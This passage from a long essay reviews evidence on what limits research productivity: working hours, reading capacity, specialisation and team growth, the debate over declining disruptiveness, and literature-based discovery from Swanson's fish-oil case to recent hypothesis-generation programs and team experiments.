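The evidence supports a weekly limit better than a daily one. In routine work, output per hour doesn't fall until about 50 hours a week, and total output stops rising somewhere between 60 and 67. The limits for research could easily be ten hours lower or higher, since the most reliable numbers come from one factory a century ago. No one has measured a daily limit, though it is reasonable to suspect that most people can do their hardest thinking for only a few hours a day.

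If the munition workers' curve applied to professors, raising their average week from 49 to 63 hours would add only seven hours' worth of output. If all of it went to research, research would rise from 18 to 25 effective hours, or by 39%, but professors would lose 14 hours of private life and might get less done in later weeks. Moving seven hours from other duties to research would produce the same increase without lengthening the week. A four-hour daily limit would not restrict the average professor much either, since 18 hours of research over five days is only 3.6 hours a day.

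It would matter more for researchers with no other duties. On the munition workers' curve, such a person could do at most the equivalent of 56 normal hours of research a week, a third of the 168 hours a program could work. If only four hours a day were productive, the person would manage 28 hours a week, or a sixth, even with no days off.

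## How specialised researchers have become, from papers and patents

How much one person can know also limits research, and this limit has probably tightened over time. Great inventors began their careers later and later over the twentieth century. Towards the end of the century, ordinary inventors also changed fields less often and worked in larger teams. It is less clear whether individual scientists are still becoming more specialised, and how much science loses when specialists replace people with wider knowledge.

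### How much a scientist can read

The National Science Board counted about 3.3 million new science and engineering articles in 2022. The total depends on which journals an index includes. Hanson and colleagues (2024), in *The Strain on Scientific Publishing*, counted only articles in journals that two large indexes both cover, and found about 2.8 million for the same year, 47% more than in 2016.

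*Scholarly Article Seeking, Reading, and Use* (Carol Tenopir, Donald King and colleagues, 2015) reports that American academics read an average of 22 articles a month in 2012, or 264 a year, compared with about 150 a year in 1977. Each reading took about half an hour. Respondents reported how many articles they had read in the past month, counting only those they had read beyond the title and abstract. Like estimates of working hours, these figures depend on memory, and some people may count a quick look at two pages.

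At that rate, an academic reads the equivalent of one in 12,500 of the articles published each year. Someone who did nothing but read for 1,600 hours a year, at half an hour per article, would read 3,200, or about one in a thousand.

The share also shrinks over time, as *As Science Evolves* explains with a simple formula. If a person has time to learn Q papers and the world contains N, the share that he or she knows is

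s = Q ÷ N.

If the amount a researcher reads (Q) stays the same, the share of the literature they read (s) falls at the rate the literature (N) grows. If the literature grows by 4% a year, the share halves about every 18 years. Academics did increase their reading between 1977 and 2012, but only by about 1.6% a year.

These figures exaggerate how much newcomers must learn, because most papers matter only to a few specialists and textbooks condense many old results into a few pages. The obstacle for newcomers is the knowledge they need before they can do anything new, and nobody has measured that directly.

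### Longer training or narrower expertise

Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, built a model of how newcomers respond when the knowledge they need grows. (He and Charles Jones of Stanford are different economists.) Each person in the model decides at the start of life whether to become an ordinary worker or an innovator. An innovator also chooses an area of application, such as aircraft or drugs, and how much of the knowledge behind it to learn.

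Jones pictures that knowledge as a circle. The depth D is the amount a person would have to learn to master the whole circle, and the breadth b is the fraction that he or she decides to master. The innovator therefore learns an amount b × D, at a cost of

E = (b × D)^ε,

where ε is a positive number that sets how steeply the cost rises with the amount learned. Jones adds four assumptions.

1. Depth grows as technology advances.
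2. People with broader knowledge have more ideas, because they can combine more facts and methods.
3. People in a crowded specialty have fewer new ideas each, because they duplicate one another's work.
4. Carrying out an idea requires the whole circle, so people who know only part of it must form a team that covers the rest.

It follows that innovators spend a constant proportion of their lifetime income on education. As the economy grows and incomes rise, each generation learns more than the last, but it becomes narrower only if depth, D, grows faster than the amount each person learns. If D doubles while newcomers learn 40% more, their breadth falls to 1.4 ÷ 2, or 70% of its old value. Someone who would once have mastered half the circle now masters 35% of it, so the smallest team that can carry out an idea grows from two people to three.

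The model also predicts that people in deep fields invest only as much in education as people who design toys. Innovators move towards fields that are easier to learn or richer in opportunities, and crowding there lowers what each of them earns. This movement continues until every field offers the same lifetime income. Education takes a constant proportion of that income, so investment in it is also the same in every field. People in deeper fields therefore master a smaller part of the circle and rely on larger teams.

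Jones assumes that teams can be formed and run without effort or expense. In the model, specialisation does harm only because people with narrower knowledge have fewer ideas. Members of real teams also spend time explaining things to one another and sometimes misunderstand, so the true loss from specialisation could be greater.

### Inventors' ages, fields and teams

Jones compared the model with the roughly 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. He looked at how three measures varied over time and across 36 technological categories.

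| Measure | Change over time | Differences between fields |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years per decade | Average of 29 in 31 of 36 categories |
| Chance that a solo inventor changes field between patents | Down about 6% per decade | Lower where more earlier work lies behind a patent |
| Inventors per patent | Up from 1.73 to 2.33 | From 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs |

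All six results agree with the model, but the results for age are the weakest. Patents don't give inventors' ages, so Jones searched a website that drew on public records and found birth dates for 56,281 people, about 7.5% of American inventors. He needed a postcode for each search, and patents gave one only for inventors who had not yet assigned their rights to a company or university. Jones warns that the sample is not random, although adjusting for the differences he could observe hardly changed the results.

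Jones also kept only people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, to exclude older inventors whose first patents came before the data begin. Any age window pulls each field's average age at first patent towards the middle of the window, so the close agreement between fields is less striking than it looks, even though he found it with other windows too.

To measure changes of field, he used only inventors who worked alone, because an inventor in a team can enter a new field with a colleague's help. There were 414 technical classes, and a solo inventor's next patent was in a different class about half the time. This share fell by about three percentage points per decade. The decline appears in 34 of the 36 categories and is statistically significant in 20. But solo inventors are an increasingly unusual group, so the trend may not apply to other inventors.

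Jones measured depth by counting the patents that each patent cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Where this tree of citations was larger, teams were larger and solo inventors changed fields less often. Where the trees were largest, an increase of one standard deviation in the measure went with about one extra team member, but a rise of at most 0.1 years in inventors' age at first patent.

How much credit the model deserves depends partly on whether it came before the facts it explains, because fitting known facts is easier than predicting unknown ones. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Jones (2005) derived six predictions and then tested them. In the 2008 version of the article, he began with six facts and built a model to explain them.

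Jones accepts that longer training and narrower specialisation could each have another explanation, so he relies on their occurring together. He argues that people who train longer should become broader if the amount to learn stays the same, so if they become narrower instead, there must be more to learn before they reach the frontier. This reasoning is persuasive only if the extra years go into learning. American biomedical scientists, for example, now wait longer for their first major grant partly because too many people compete for too little money. Employers may also keep inventors on one product line for commercial reasons. Both trends could therefore appear without any growth in the burden of knowledge, though it would be odd for such different causes to affect nearly every field of technology.

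### The age of great inventors

Records of famous discoveries go back much further than the patent data. Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, collected the ages at which 544 Nobel prizewinners did their prizewinning work, and added 286 inventors from two almanacs of technology. The average age at the great achievement rose by five or six years over the twentieth century, and by about eight years when he compared people in the same field and from the same country.

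Part of this increase reflects an older population. When there are more 50-year-olds, they make more of the discoveries. Jones separated this effect from changes in the ages at which people are productive, using census data on the ages of the American population, workers, and scientists and engineers. About 40% of the eight-year rise came from the ageing population and 60% from the change in productive ages. He estimates that great innovators typically started active research at 23 in 1900 and at 31 in 2000. Later innovators did not make up for the late start with more discoveries after middle age, so their expected lifetime output fell by about 30%.

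Longer formal education explains about half of the eight-year delay in starting research, since Nobel prizewinners received their highest degree about four years later at the end of the century than at the beginning. The rest must come from later training, such as postdoctoral posts, or from causes unrelated to learning.

The two world wars provide a natural experiment on whether training is necessary. Jones looked at future prizewinners who had finished their first degree but not their doctorate when a war broke out. They received their doctorates about two years later than others, so they evidently had to make up the lost training. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their great discoveries two to three years later, but the First World War had little effect on the age of discovery.

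Jones gives reasons to doubt two other explanations for the late start. The first is that people study longer because they expect to live longer. But Americans who reached the age of ten in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and few great discoveries come after that age. The second is that research has become more expensive, so scientists need a long record before anyone will fund them. But economists rarely need large grants, and the age at which they did their prizewinning work also rose.

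The amount researchers must learn before they reach the frontier can also fall. In physics, the ages at which people earned their doctorates and made their great achievements dropped in the early twentieth century and reached a minimum in the late 1920s, just as physicists were completing quantum mechanics. Much of the older theory no longer helped with the new problems, so young people could reach the frontier quickly. The ages have risen since. One episode in one field is weak evidence, but it suggests that the limit on how far a person's knowledge can reach is not entirely fixed. A new theory can replace much of what students had to learn, and better teaching could help them learn the rest faster.

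### The growth of teams

The increase in teamwork is much easier to measure than training or breadth, because almost every paper lists its authors. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) covers 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Social scientists wrote 17.5% of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. The arts and humanities were the only fields where single authors still wrote more than 90% of papers.

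Several causes besides specialisation could explain this growth. Expensive equipment forces scientists to share, but that cannot explain the growth in mathematics, where the proportion of papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57%. The larger number of researchers, which might make partners easier to find, probably explains little, because when a scientific field doubled in size, its average team grew by only about 2%. Cheaper travel and communication probably helped, as did a greater willingness to list people as authors, at least in medicine and particle physics. The growth of teams is therefore consistent with the burden of knowledge but does not prove it.

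Papers by teams have also become more highly cited relative to papers by single authors. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many citations in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. By the end of the period, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to reach 1,000 citations. Removing authors' citations of their own work reduces the team advantage by only 5% to 10%. These comparisons are per paper and don't account for the number of authors. If four people write a paper that receives twice as many citations as one person's paper, there are half as many citations per author. The four may still be more productive if each spends less than half as much time on the paper as a single author would.

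More recent data show the same trend in patents. *Ideas and Firm Dynamics When It Takes Two to Tango* (Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang, 2026) finds that teams produced fewer than half of US patents in 1976 and more than 80% in 2018. In about 90% of these teams, all the inventors worked for the same firm. Over the same period, the share of inventors working for large innovative firms rose about six times as much as the share of all workers employed by large firms in general.

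Kim and colleagues attribute this concentration to the choice of partners, because a firm with many inventors is more likely to contain two who work together unusually well. This could happen even if no inventor knew less than before. But it does limit how far teams can make up for narrow expertise, since most inventors can combine their knowledge only with people their employer has already hired. That restriction comes from contracts and company boundaries, which governments and firms could change.

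### Whether individual scientists are narrower

Larger teams do not prove that their members know less. In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues tried to measure the breadth of individual scientists. They sorted papers into 292 fields and calculated the share of each scientist's papers in his or her main field. Someone with six of ten papers in organic chemistry scores 0.6. They call people who score 0.5 or more specialists and everyone else generalists.

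The share of generalists fell from about 49% in the 1960s to 36% in the 2010s. These results cover 2.8 million scientists from 1960 to 2020, although the paper's abstract gives 2.3 million scholars over a century. Among scientists with enough papers to follow over time, 77% stayed on the same side of the line between generalists and specialists during their careers.

Risha and colleagues interpret this stability as a sign that breadth is a personal trait, but an inborn trait could hardly become so much rarer in 50 years. Either fewer generalists now enter or stay in science, or young scientists specialise early and stay specialised. Universities could influence both through admissions, training and promotion.

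The study may exaggerate the decline in breadth because it counts only papers on which the scientist is the first author. In many fields, the first author is usually the junior person who did most of the work, and the head of the laboratory is listed last. As teams have grown, a larger share of a scientist's first-authored papers may come from the years around the doctorate, when most people work on one subject. If the scientist later contributes to several fields as a senior author, the measure of breadth leaves out that work.

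Nee, Zhong and Ni found no such narrowing in recent years in a small preprint, *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (September 2026). They measured breadth in three ways, using a random sample of 47,959 articles from six fields, published between 2010 and 2025.

| Measure | Sample | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the topics of a paper, 2010–2022 | Articles with exactly three topics | Down 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
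| Distance between the works a paper cites, 2010–2022 | 2,619 articles | Up about 0.002 a year, possibly zero |
| Breadth of an author's previous five years of work, 2010–2014 to 2019–2022 | About 1,300 established authors over the whole study | Up 0.019, possibly zero |

The average team grew by 37% between 2010 and 2022. The fall in topic distance is small compared with the difference between fields. In 2010–2014, engineering papers averaged 0.54 on this scale and medical papers 0.41. Still, papers have become slightly narrower while drawing on knowledge at least as varied as before. This could happen if scientists divide problems into smaller pieces but still read outside their own subject.

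The preprint contradicts the longer study less than it seems to. At the rate that Risha and colleagues measured, the share of generalists would fall by only about two percentage points between the two periods that Nee and colleagues compare. Each period includes about 300 authors, so chance alone could easily change the share by four points. The preprint also includes authors in any position on a paper, which avoids the possible bias from first authorship. Over half a century, individual scientists have probably become more specialised, but nobody has shown that they have done so over the past 15 years.

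### What breadth earns

If broad knowledge produced much better research, scientists would have a strong reason to resist specialisation. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked for such an advantage in 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often scientists cite both in the same paper with how often this would happen by chance. A pair is atypical if it appears less often than expected.

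Papers were most likely to be highly cited when they drew mostly on very conventional combinations of earlier work but included a few unusual ones. About 9% of such papers were among the 5% most cited in their field, nearly twice the average rate, compared with about 2% of papers with neither feature. Teams were 38% more likely than single authors to add unusual combinations to familiar material. On this evidence, a good paper needs thorough knowledge of one area and a little knowledge from elsewhere, which is much less demanding than mastering several disciplines.

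Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2017), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, followed almost 900 scientists at American research centres who had published about 32,000 articles. Those who did more interdisciplinary work received more citations but published fewer papers. They may have needed more time to learn and to coordinate with colleagues, which would be hard to change. Or reviewers may have treated their papers more harshly, which journals could address.

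Scientists are less likely to produce a highly cited paper when they move far from their earlier work. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured the size of such moves by scientists and inventors, using about 26 million papers and 1.7 million patents. For papers, they compared the journals a scientist cited in a new paper with those the scientist had cited before. Of the papers closest to the author's previous work, 7.4% were in the top 5% for citations, compared with only 2.2% of those furthest from it. The researchers call this difference the pivot penalty, and it has grown over the past five decades.

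Hill and colleagues also found the penalty when outside events, such as the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, led scientists to change subject. This makes it more likely that moving itself causes the penalty, rather than that scientists move when their research is already going badly. The burden of knowledge would also produce a growing penalty, because newcomers to a field would have more to catch up on. But unfamiliar authors may also attract fewer readers, and citations cannot be used to distinguish a lack of knowledge from a lack of reputation.

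The preprint by Nee and colleagues found a similar pattern. Papers received more citations when their authors had done more previous work in the same subfield. An increase of one standard deviation in this depth of experience was associated with an 8.2% higher score on a citation index. The same increase in breadth was associated with a score only 1.8% higher, which could easily be due to chance. The sample for this comparison had only 959 authors, and people with long experience in a subfield may also have more friends there who cite them.

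These results are compatible, because a paper can combine distant ideas even if none of its authors changes field. For example, a chemist and a statistician can each contribute what they already know. Specialisation would do little harm if teams could combine knowledge as well as one person can.

### Whether teams replace the generalist

Risha and colleagues tested this by comparing interdisciplinary teams made up only of generalists with teams made up only of specialists from different fields. Leaving out mixed teams made the comparison clearer, but many laboratories use such teams.

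They judged the papers by how unusual their combinations of journals were and by how far they displaced earlier work, which is called disruption. As teams covered more fields, both generalist and specialist teams produced more unusual combinations and less disruptive work, but the generalists' advantage in unusual combinations grew. Generalist teams were 31% more likely than specialist teams to write a paper among the 5% most disruptive, after adjustment for team size, year of publication and the members' average career age. That would raise a 5% chance to about 6.5%.

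If the difference is real, some ideas may arise only when one person knows two fields. Specialists may not recognise that a colleague's method would solve their own problem, and so may never ask about it. Risha and colleagues recommend that funders support people with broad knowledge and bring them together, instead of assembling specialists.

The comparison is not conclusive, because scientists were not randomly assigned to teams. Generalists may be more able, choose riskier problems or have more freedom from their employers, and the adjustments account for none of these. The result for unusual combinations is also partly circular, because people who publish in many fields know those fields' journals and will naturally cite them together. An experiment that brought together people with different knowledge would provide better evidence.

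### The dispute over disruptive papers

The measure of disruption has problems of its own, and they affect the best-known claim that science has become less original. For a given paper, the measure sorts later papers into three groups. Let F be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. Then

disruption = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R).

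If eight later papers cite only the new paper, one cites only its references and one cites both, the score is (8 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.7. A high score means that later scientists used the new work without going back to the earlier work it cites. The lowest possible score is −1, when every later paper cites both.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) calculated this score for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score of papers fell by about 92% in the social sciences and by almost 100% in the physical sciences. Patent scores fell similarly from 1980. Park and colleagues link these declines to scientists' use of a narrower range of earlier work, which would make specialisation a partial cause.

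Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attribute the decline to faulty records. When a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 if it has been cited at least once. Most of these papers do have references that the database failed to record, and such gaps are more common for older papers. Holst and colleagues also found that a plotting error had hidden these papers in the original charts, but the averages still included them.

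A made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that papers with complete records always average 0.02. If 20% of the papers from an early year have no recorded references, the average for that year is

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.22.

If only 2% of the papers from a later year lack references, the average score drops by more than 80%, to about 0.04, even though the research has not changed.

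Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline remains statistically significant when papers without references are removed, even in the model that Holst and colleagues designed to deal with the problem. They also object that their critics' database has nearly three times as many such papers as their own, and includes types of document with notoriously poor records.

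With tens of millions of papers, even a tiny change is statistically significant, so the size of the remaining decline matters more. Park and colleagues argue that it is large enough to be important. But reference lists have also grown longer, which makes later authors more likely to cite something on them and lowers the score of equally original work. Some decline may well be real, but a fall of more than 90% does not reliably measure how much originality has been lost.

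The same fault could affect the comparison of generalist and specialist teams. Any papers with missing references in that data would score 1 and count among the 5% most disruptive. This would make generalists look more disruptive than they are if they published more often than specialists in fields or journals with incomplete records.

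## Missed links and experiments on barriers between fields

Specialisation does most harm when two groups of researchers each have half of a useful idea and neither reads the other's work. A field becomes a knowledge silo when researchers in other fields could use its findings but seldom read or cite them. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago with no medical training, claimed to have found a missed connection of this kind in medicine just by reading. People who expect a lot from machines that read across fields often begin their argument with his case.

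### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow so much that blood stops flowing. Swanson brought together 34 articles suggesting that certain changes in the blood might help patients, mainly thinner blood and platelets that clump together less. Another 25 articles showed that fish oil in the diet causes these changes. Neither group cited the other, and apparently nobody had proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's.

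The reasoning is that if A affects B, and B affects C, then A may affect C. Here A is fish oil, B is the state of the blood and C is Raynaud's syndrome. Swanson called such results "undiscovered public knowledge", according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006). Swanson and Neil Smalheiser later wrote Arrowsmith, a program that does part of the search. A full search that starts from a disease works roughly like this.

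1. Collect the titles of articles about the disease, C, from MEDLINE, a database of medical research.
2. Pick out the terms, B, that appear in these titles more often than in the database as a whole.
3. Look up articles about each B and list the substances, A, that appear in them.
4. Rank each A by how many different Bs connect it to the disease.
5. Check that no article already links A to C, and judge whether the chain makes medical sense.

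Doctors at Albany Medical College soon tested the idea. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that they randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which. They exposed the patients' hands to cold and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Swanson presented the result as support for his general thesis in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989).

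The trial is weak evidence that fish oil helps people with Raynaud's. It did not help patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease. Among the others, the doctors could no longer provoke an attack in five of 11 patients on fish oil and one of nine on olive oil. They reported a 5% probability of such a difference arising by chance, but a standard exact test on these counts gives about 16%. They also measured several outcomes at several visits, which made a good result more likely to appear by chance.

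It is also unclear whether Swanson influenced the trial. The doctors said they ran it because these fatty acids help blood vessels cope with a poor blood supply, which specialists already knew. They presented first results in April 1988, so they must have planned the trial by 1987. If they thought of it themselves, Swanson was ahead of the specialists by perhaps a year or two.

### Magnesium and migraine

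In 1988 Swanson found eleven indirect connections suggesting that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine. One was that magnesium blocks some effects of calcium, as some migraine drugs do. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, an essay on this kind of research, counts a 1992 trial as confirmation. In later trials, Peikert and colleagues (1996) found that magnesium reduced the number of attacks, but Pfaffenrath and colleagues (1996) found no benefit.

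The link was not completely new either. *The promise of connected science* quotes the writer Michael Nielsen, who notes that a few earlier papers had tentatively connected magnesium with migraine. Swanson deserves credit for assembling scattered evidence and making the idea prominent, but this is a smaller achievement than discovering a new connection, and a good review article might have done the same.

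### How new the links were

Kostoff, Block and colleagues (2007) criticise the fish-oil case most severely, in *Literature-Related Discovery*. They list many articles from the late 1970s and early 1980s that recommended fish oil for diseases of the heart and blood vessels. The most damaging is "Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease" (Woodcock and colleagues, 1984), because hospitals commonly class Raynaud's as a peripheral vascular disease. The idea was therefore almost in print two years before Swanson published it, and whether it counts as new depends on how broadly one defines the Raynaud's literature.

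Kostoff and colleagues think specialists missed the connection because indexers had not filed the articles under Raynaud's and searchers had not used enough synonyms. If so, a few more index terms in 1984 would have led a Raynaud's specialist to the articles, and the case is weak evidence of limits on the human mind.

Swanson also knew where to look. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* points out that he had Raynaud's syndrome and migraines himself. In 2006 he suggested that endurance sports might raise the risk of an irregular heartbeat, a condition he had as a keen runner. His curiosity as a patient had narrowed the search from thousands of diseases to a few before any systematic reading began. A program that has to start from every disease faces a much harder task.

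Hindsight makes repetitions of Swanson's work look better than they are. In 1996 Michael Gordon and Robert Lindsay set out to reproduce his fish-oil result with word counts. This produced many candidate topics, and they followed up blood viscosity although it did not come first. Kostoff and colleagues see no evidence that the pair would have chosen it without knowing the answer. Fish oil then appeared as one of many possible treatments, not as the best one. Other developers also tested their systems mostly on Swanson's cases because, as Bekhuis explains, the only other agreed test was expert opinion.

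His cases prove that useful inferences can lie unnoticed between published articles. They can't show how many more there are, because nobody counted the searches that found nothing or the plausible chains that turned out to be false. After 20 years of such systems, Kostoff and colleagues concluded that most had produced no discovery and that they knew of no major benefit from any of them. They were promoting newer methods, including their own, so they had a reason to judge the older ones harshly. But a rich source of hidden knowledge should have produced at least one well-known treatment by 2007.

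### Hit rates of later systems

Developers usually test newer systems more fairly, by giving a program only what was published before a certain date and checking whether its proposals appear in later publications. This removes the temptation to steer towards a known answer, at least if the developers fix their method in advance. *Large-Scale Validation of Hypothesis Generation Systems via Candidate Ranking* (2018) notes weaknesses in other tests, since lists of correct answers tend to be small and expert reviews are slow and open to bias. *Dyport* (2023) still describes evaluation as one of the field's major problems, partly because a program can score well by proposing trivial links.

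Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known test of this kind on 3.3 million abstracts in materials science. Their program represented each word as a list of 200 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts got similar numbers. It then ranked materials by how close they were to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. According to *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, the top 50 materials were eight times as likely to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years as materials picked at random, and three times as likely as materials whose electronic structure made them plausible candidates. The second comparison is fairer because a chemist wouldn't pick at random from all materials.

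A recent system generates whole hypotheses instead of pairs of words. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) restricted its program to literature from before 1 January 2026, then searched later papers for matches to 103 hypotheses. It found matches for 40 (39%). Some databases date papers later than they first became public, so a few of the matching papers may predate the cut-off. Counting only matches in the preprint archive, which has reliable dates, leaves 27 (26%). The rate varied from 17% to 67% between topics, so the average depends heavily on which topics the developers chose.

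A hit in such a test means that somebody published a similar idea, whether or not the idea was right. Research usually takes many months, so most of the scientists who published in 2026 must have started before the program made its proposal. A high hit rate here shows that a program can keep up with researchers, but it also suggests that the program added little, since they would have had these ideas without it.

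The older method of counting shared terms has a different problem. Kim and Song (2019), in *A context-based ABC model for literature-based discovery*, warn that it produces many irrelevant chains, because two articles can share a term without discussing the same biological process. Experts therefore have to check the results. Moreau, Hardiman and colleagues examined eight recent discoveries and found that the method has worked where people narrowed the search a great deal in advance, but they found little evidence that it is useful in broader searches. King recommends that programs compare articles' claims and the evidence for them instead of their words. Language models may be able to do this much better than the systems of the 1990s, but they would still need experiments to find out which claims are true.

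### Hypotheses that researchers are unlikely to reach

If programs mostly find what people would soon find anyway, it might be better to make them look elsewhere. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) built a model to predict where scientists will look, then used it to search where they probably won't.

The model is a random walk through publication records. It starts from a property, such as being useful against a disease, and jumps to an article that mentions it. From there it picks one of the article's authors or materials, jumps to another article with the same author or material, and so on. A step from author to author imitates a conversation between colleagues, and a step from material to material imitates reading. If the walks often reach a material, someone interested in the property will probably come across it.

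This worked better than analysing text alone. Using only publications from before 2001, the model predicted later discoveries of energy materials about twice as precisely as the text-only method of Tshitoyan and colleagues. It was 43% more precise in predicting new uses of existing drugs against 100 diseases. For COVID-19, 38% of its top 50 candidates were in clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text-only method. The paper describes this as an improvement of up to 400%, but an increase from 10% to 38% is 280%. The model could also predict who would make a discovery. Of the 50 scientists it ranked as most likely to discover thermoelectric or ferroelectric materials, 40% published such a discovery within a year.

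The COVID-19 figures again measure what people tried, and most of the existing drugs that doctors tested against the disease did not help. This does not weaken the model's evidence about researchers. If their past papers and co-authors are enough to predict what they will study next, they mostly choose ideas close to their existing work, and a promising combination can go unstudied for a long time if nobody works close to both parts of it.

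To find such combinations, Sourati and Evans measured how many steps through shared authors separate a material from a property. They combined this distance with a score for scientific plausibility, based on the text of articles. In outline, the total is

(1 − |β|) × plausibility + β × distance,

where β runs from −1 to 1. At zero only plausibility counts. Negative values favour ideas that scientists are likely to have soon, and positive values favour ideas that they are unlikely to have, which Sourati and Evans call "alien".

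As β rose, scientists published fewer of the proposed ideas, and for most of the materials and about 70% of the diseases they took longer to reach those they did publish. The method almost guarantees this, since it selects for distance. But the quality of the ideas, scored using physical theory or maps of how proteins interact, held up until β was about 0.4, and for some properties the scores rose above those of published discoveries. This suggests that scientists don't always pursue the best ideas first, because if they did, the ideas they avoid should look clearly worse.

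These scores are estimates, available for fewer than half of the properties, and no laboratory tested the proposals. A drug can act on proteins close to those involved in a disease and still do nothing for patients. Scientists may also avoid a material for reasons the score leaves out, such as toxicity or cost. The result makes it plausible that researchers pursue the same ideas more than they should, but the value of the neglected ideas is unknown.

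Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, applied a similar idea to research on language models. They divided 16,068 papers into 273 recurring ideas, which can form about 3.4 million combinations of three. One model scored how well the ideas in a combination fit together, and another scored how close the combination is to existing authors' work. They could not reuse Sourati and Evans's measure of distance because almost any two ideas in machine learning are within two steps of each other through shared papers and authors. Researchers there already move freely between topics, so such barriers differ between fields.

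Artiles and colleagues then built the scores using only data from before 2025 and tested them on papers from 2025. In a selection of less than 1% of all combinations, those that appeared in 2025 were 35.9 times as common as expected by chance, so the selection included at most 36% of them. For strictly new combinations, the best result was only 3.24 times chance. Most of the higher figure therefore seems to come from combinations that people had already used. Real novelty is much harder to predict, as one would expect if it often depends on things that nobody has written down yet.

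### Sudden access to new knowledge

Publication records show what researchers did with the knowledge they had. To find out what they do with more, economists have looked for outside events that suddenly gave researchers access to a body of knowledge.

The Soviet collapse, which sent many mathematicians abroad, also released decades of work that Western mathematicians had hardly seen. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016) used this release to test whether a larger stock of knowledge makes teams grow, as the burden of knowledge hypothesis predicts. It compared branches of theoretical mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strong with branches where they had been weak. After 1990, teams grew faster in the branches where Soviet researchers had been strong, and researchers in those branches also cited more Soviet publications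 and became more specialised.

Cheaper travel and email cannot easily explain the result, since they reached all branches of mathematics at about the same time. The effect of the new knowledge is harder to separate from that of the émigrés, who settled in the same branches and provided extra partners and competition for posts. The increase in Soviet citations and specialisation fits the burden of knowledge better, and the result is probably the best causal evidence that people respond to a larger stock of knowledge by dividing it up.

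The same event shows that the value of breadth depends on how fast a field moves. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) found that generalists did better in branches of mathematics that changed slowly, while specialists gained the advantage in branches that Soviet work had sped up. Someone who divides their time between several subjects can keep up only if none of them changes too quickly.

Microsoft's Kinect, launched in November 2010, made specialist knowledge unnecessary for many purposes. It was a $150 video game accessory that tracked players' movements in three dimensions, and within days hobbyists had written free software to connect it to ordinary computers. Until then, researchers who wanted such data had usually needed expensive equipment and a colleague who understood it. Because the Kinect wasn't designed for research, its launch was close to a natural experiment.

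Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, found that easier access to motion-sensing expertise changed who worked with whom. Generalists could now handle motion sensing without a specialist in it. This freed a place in the team, and instead of working alone they collaborated more with specialists from other fields.

An automated reader might have either effect. Scientists may specialise further, as the mathematicians did, if it shows them many more relevant results, or work across more fields if it lets them use a method without years of study. The Kinect is the more encouraging precedent, but it replaced a well-defined technical skill, and much of what specialists know is harder to build into a device.

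### Mixed teams and brief meetings

Managers and funders can also bring different kinds of knowledge together deliberately. Boudreau and Kaushik (2024), in *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams*, randomly assigned 872 adults from fields such as business, computer science, law and health to 218 teams of four. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the comparison between generalist and specialist teams. Each team had three weeks to design a new information technology product, and senior executives scored the results.

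Teams with a moderate mix of fields did best. Very mixed teams produced lower-quality designs overall, though their ideas were more novel than those of other teams whose designs were equally good. The best arrangement was two people from one relevant field and two from another. A single member from a field made no measurable difference, perhaps because one person finds it hard to get three strangers to accept unfamiliar ideas.

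The composition of teams explained almost a quarter of the differences in their scores. Subgroups of people with the same background accounted for 54% of that quarter, while diversity itself accounted for only about 6% of it, or about 1.5% of all the differences between teams. The team members were strangers who designed a product over the internet in three weeks, and a research group that works together for years has more time to learn from an unusual member. Still, putting people with different knowledge in a team does not necessarily lead them to combine it.

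Even finding a collaborator is difficult. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Boudreau, Brady and colleagues worked with about 400 scientists interested in a grant competition at Harvard Medical School. They randomly assigned the scientists to different rooms for 90 minutes of structured conversation about their research. Pairs who had shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than pairs who had not.

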